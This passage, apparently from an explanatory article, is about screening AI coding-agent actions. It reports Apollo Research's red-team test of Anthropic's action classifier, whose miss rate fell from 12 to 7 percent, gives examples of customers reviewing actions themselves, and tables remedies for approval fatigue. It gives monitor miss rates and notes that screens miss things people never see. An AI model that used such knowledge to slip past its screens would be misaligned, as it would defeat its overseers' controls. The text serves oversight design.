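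Developers can improve an automated screen in ways they can't improve a tired reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Some of the attacks in that test were new to Anthropic. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the figures don't measure how often the classifier misses an agent's ordinary mistakes.

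Some users still review certain actions themselves even when a screen is available. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each action when a session can change production systems. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reviews what Claude writes about colleagues' code before it goes out, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their examples don't show how common such habits are. But it makes sense to review messages to colleagues manually, since only the sender knows what they want to say.

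| Remedy | What it assumes | Verdict for approval requests |
|---|---|---|
| Forced delay | The message is rare | Suitable for a few serious actions; on every request it encourages people to turn requests off |
| Moving the mouse across a detail or retyping it | One visible detail reveals the danger | Useful for a recipient, folder or amount; no help with scripts or harm spread over several steps |
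| Varied appearance | People have stopped noticing a familiar design | Partly carries over, but doesn't show which detail matters |
| Immediate cost for mistakes | People find out that they made a mistake | Rarely met, because much harm is invisible; planted tests could help |
| Prominent safe choice | The system knows which choice is safe | Unsuitable for ordinary requests; useful after accurate screening or when a reversible option exists |
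| Broad standing permissions | Later actions will be like the one approved | Fewer requests, but little protection; narrow permissions are better |
| Rules written in advance | The rules settle decisions | Weak when people choose "ask"; specific prohibitions are more promising |
| Fewer false alarms | Something can detect danger | Carries over best, through screening, but people never see what the screen misses |
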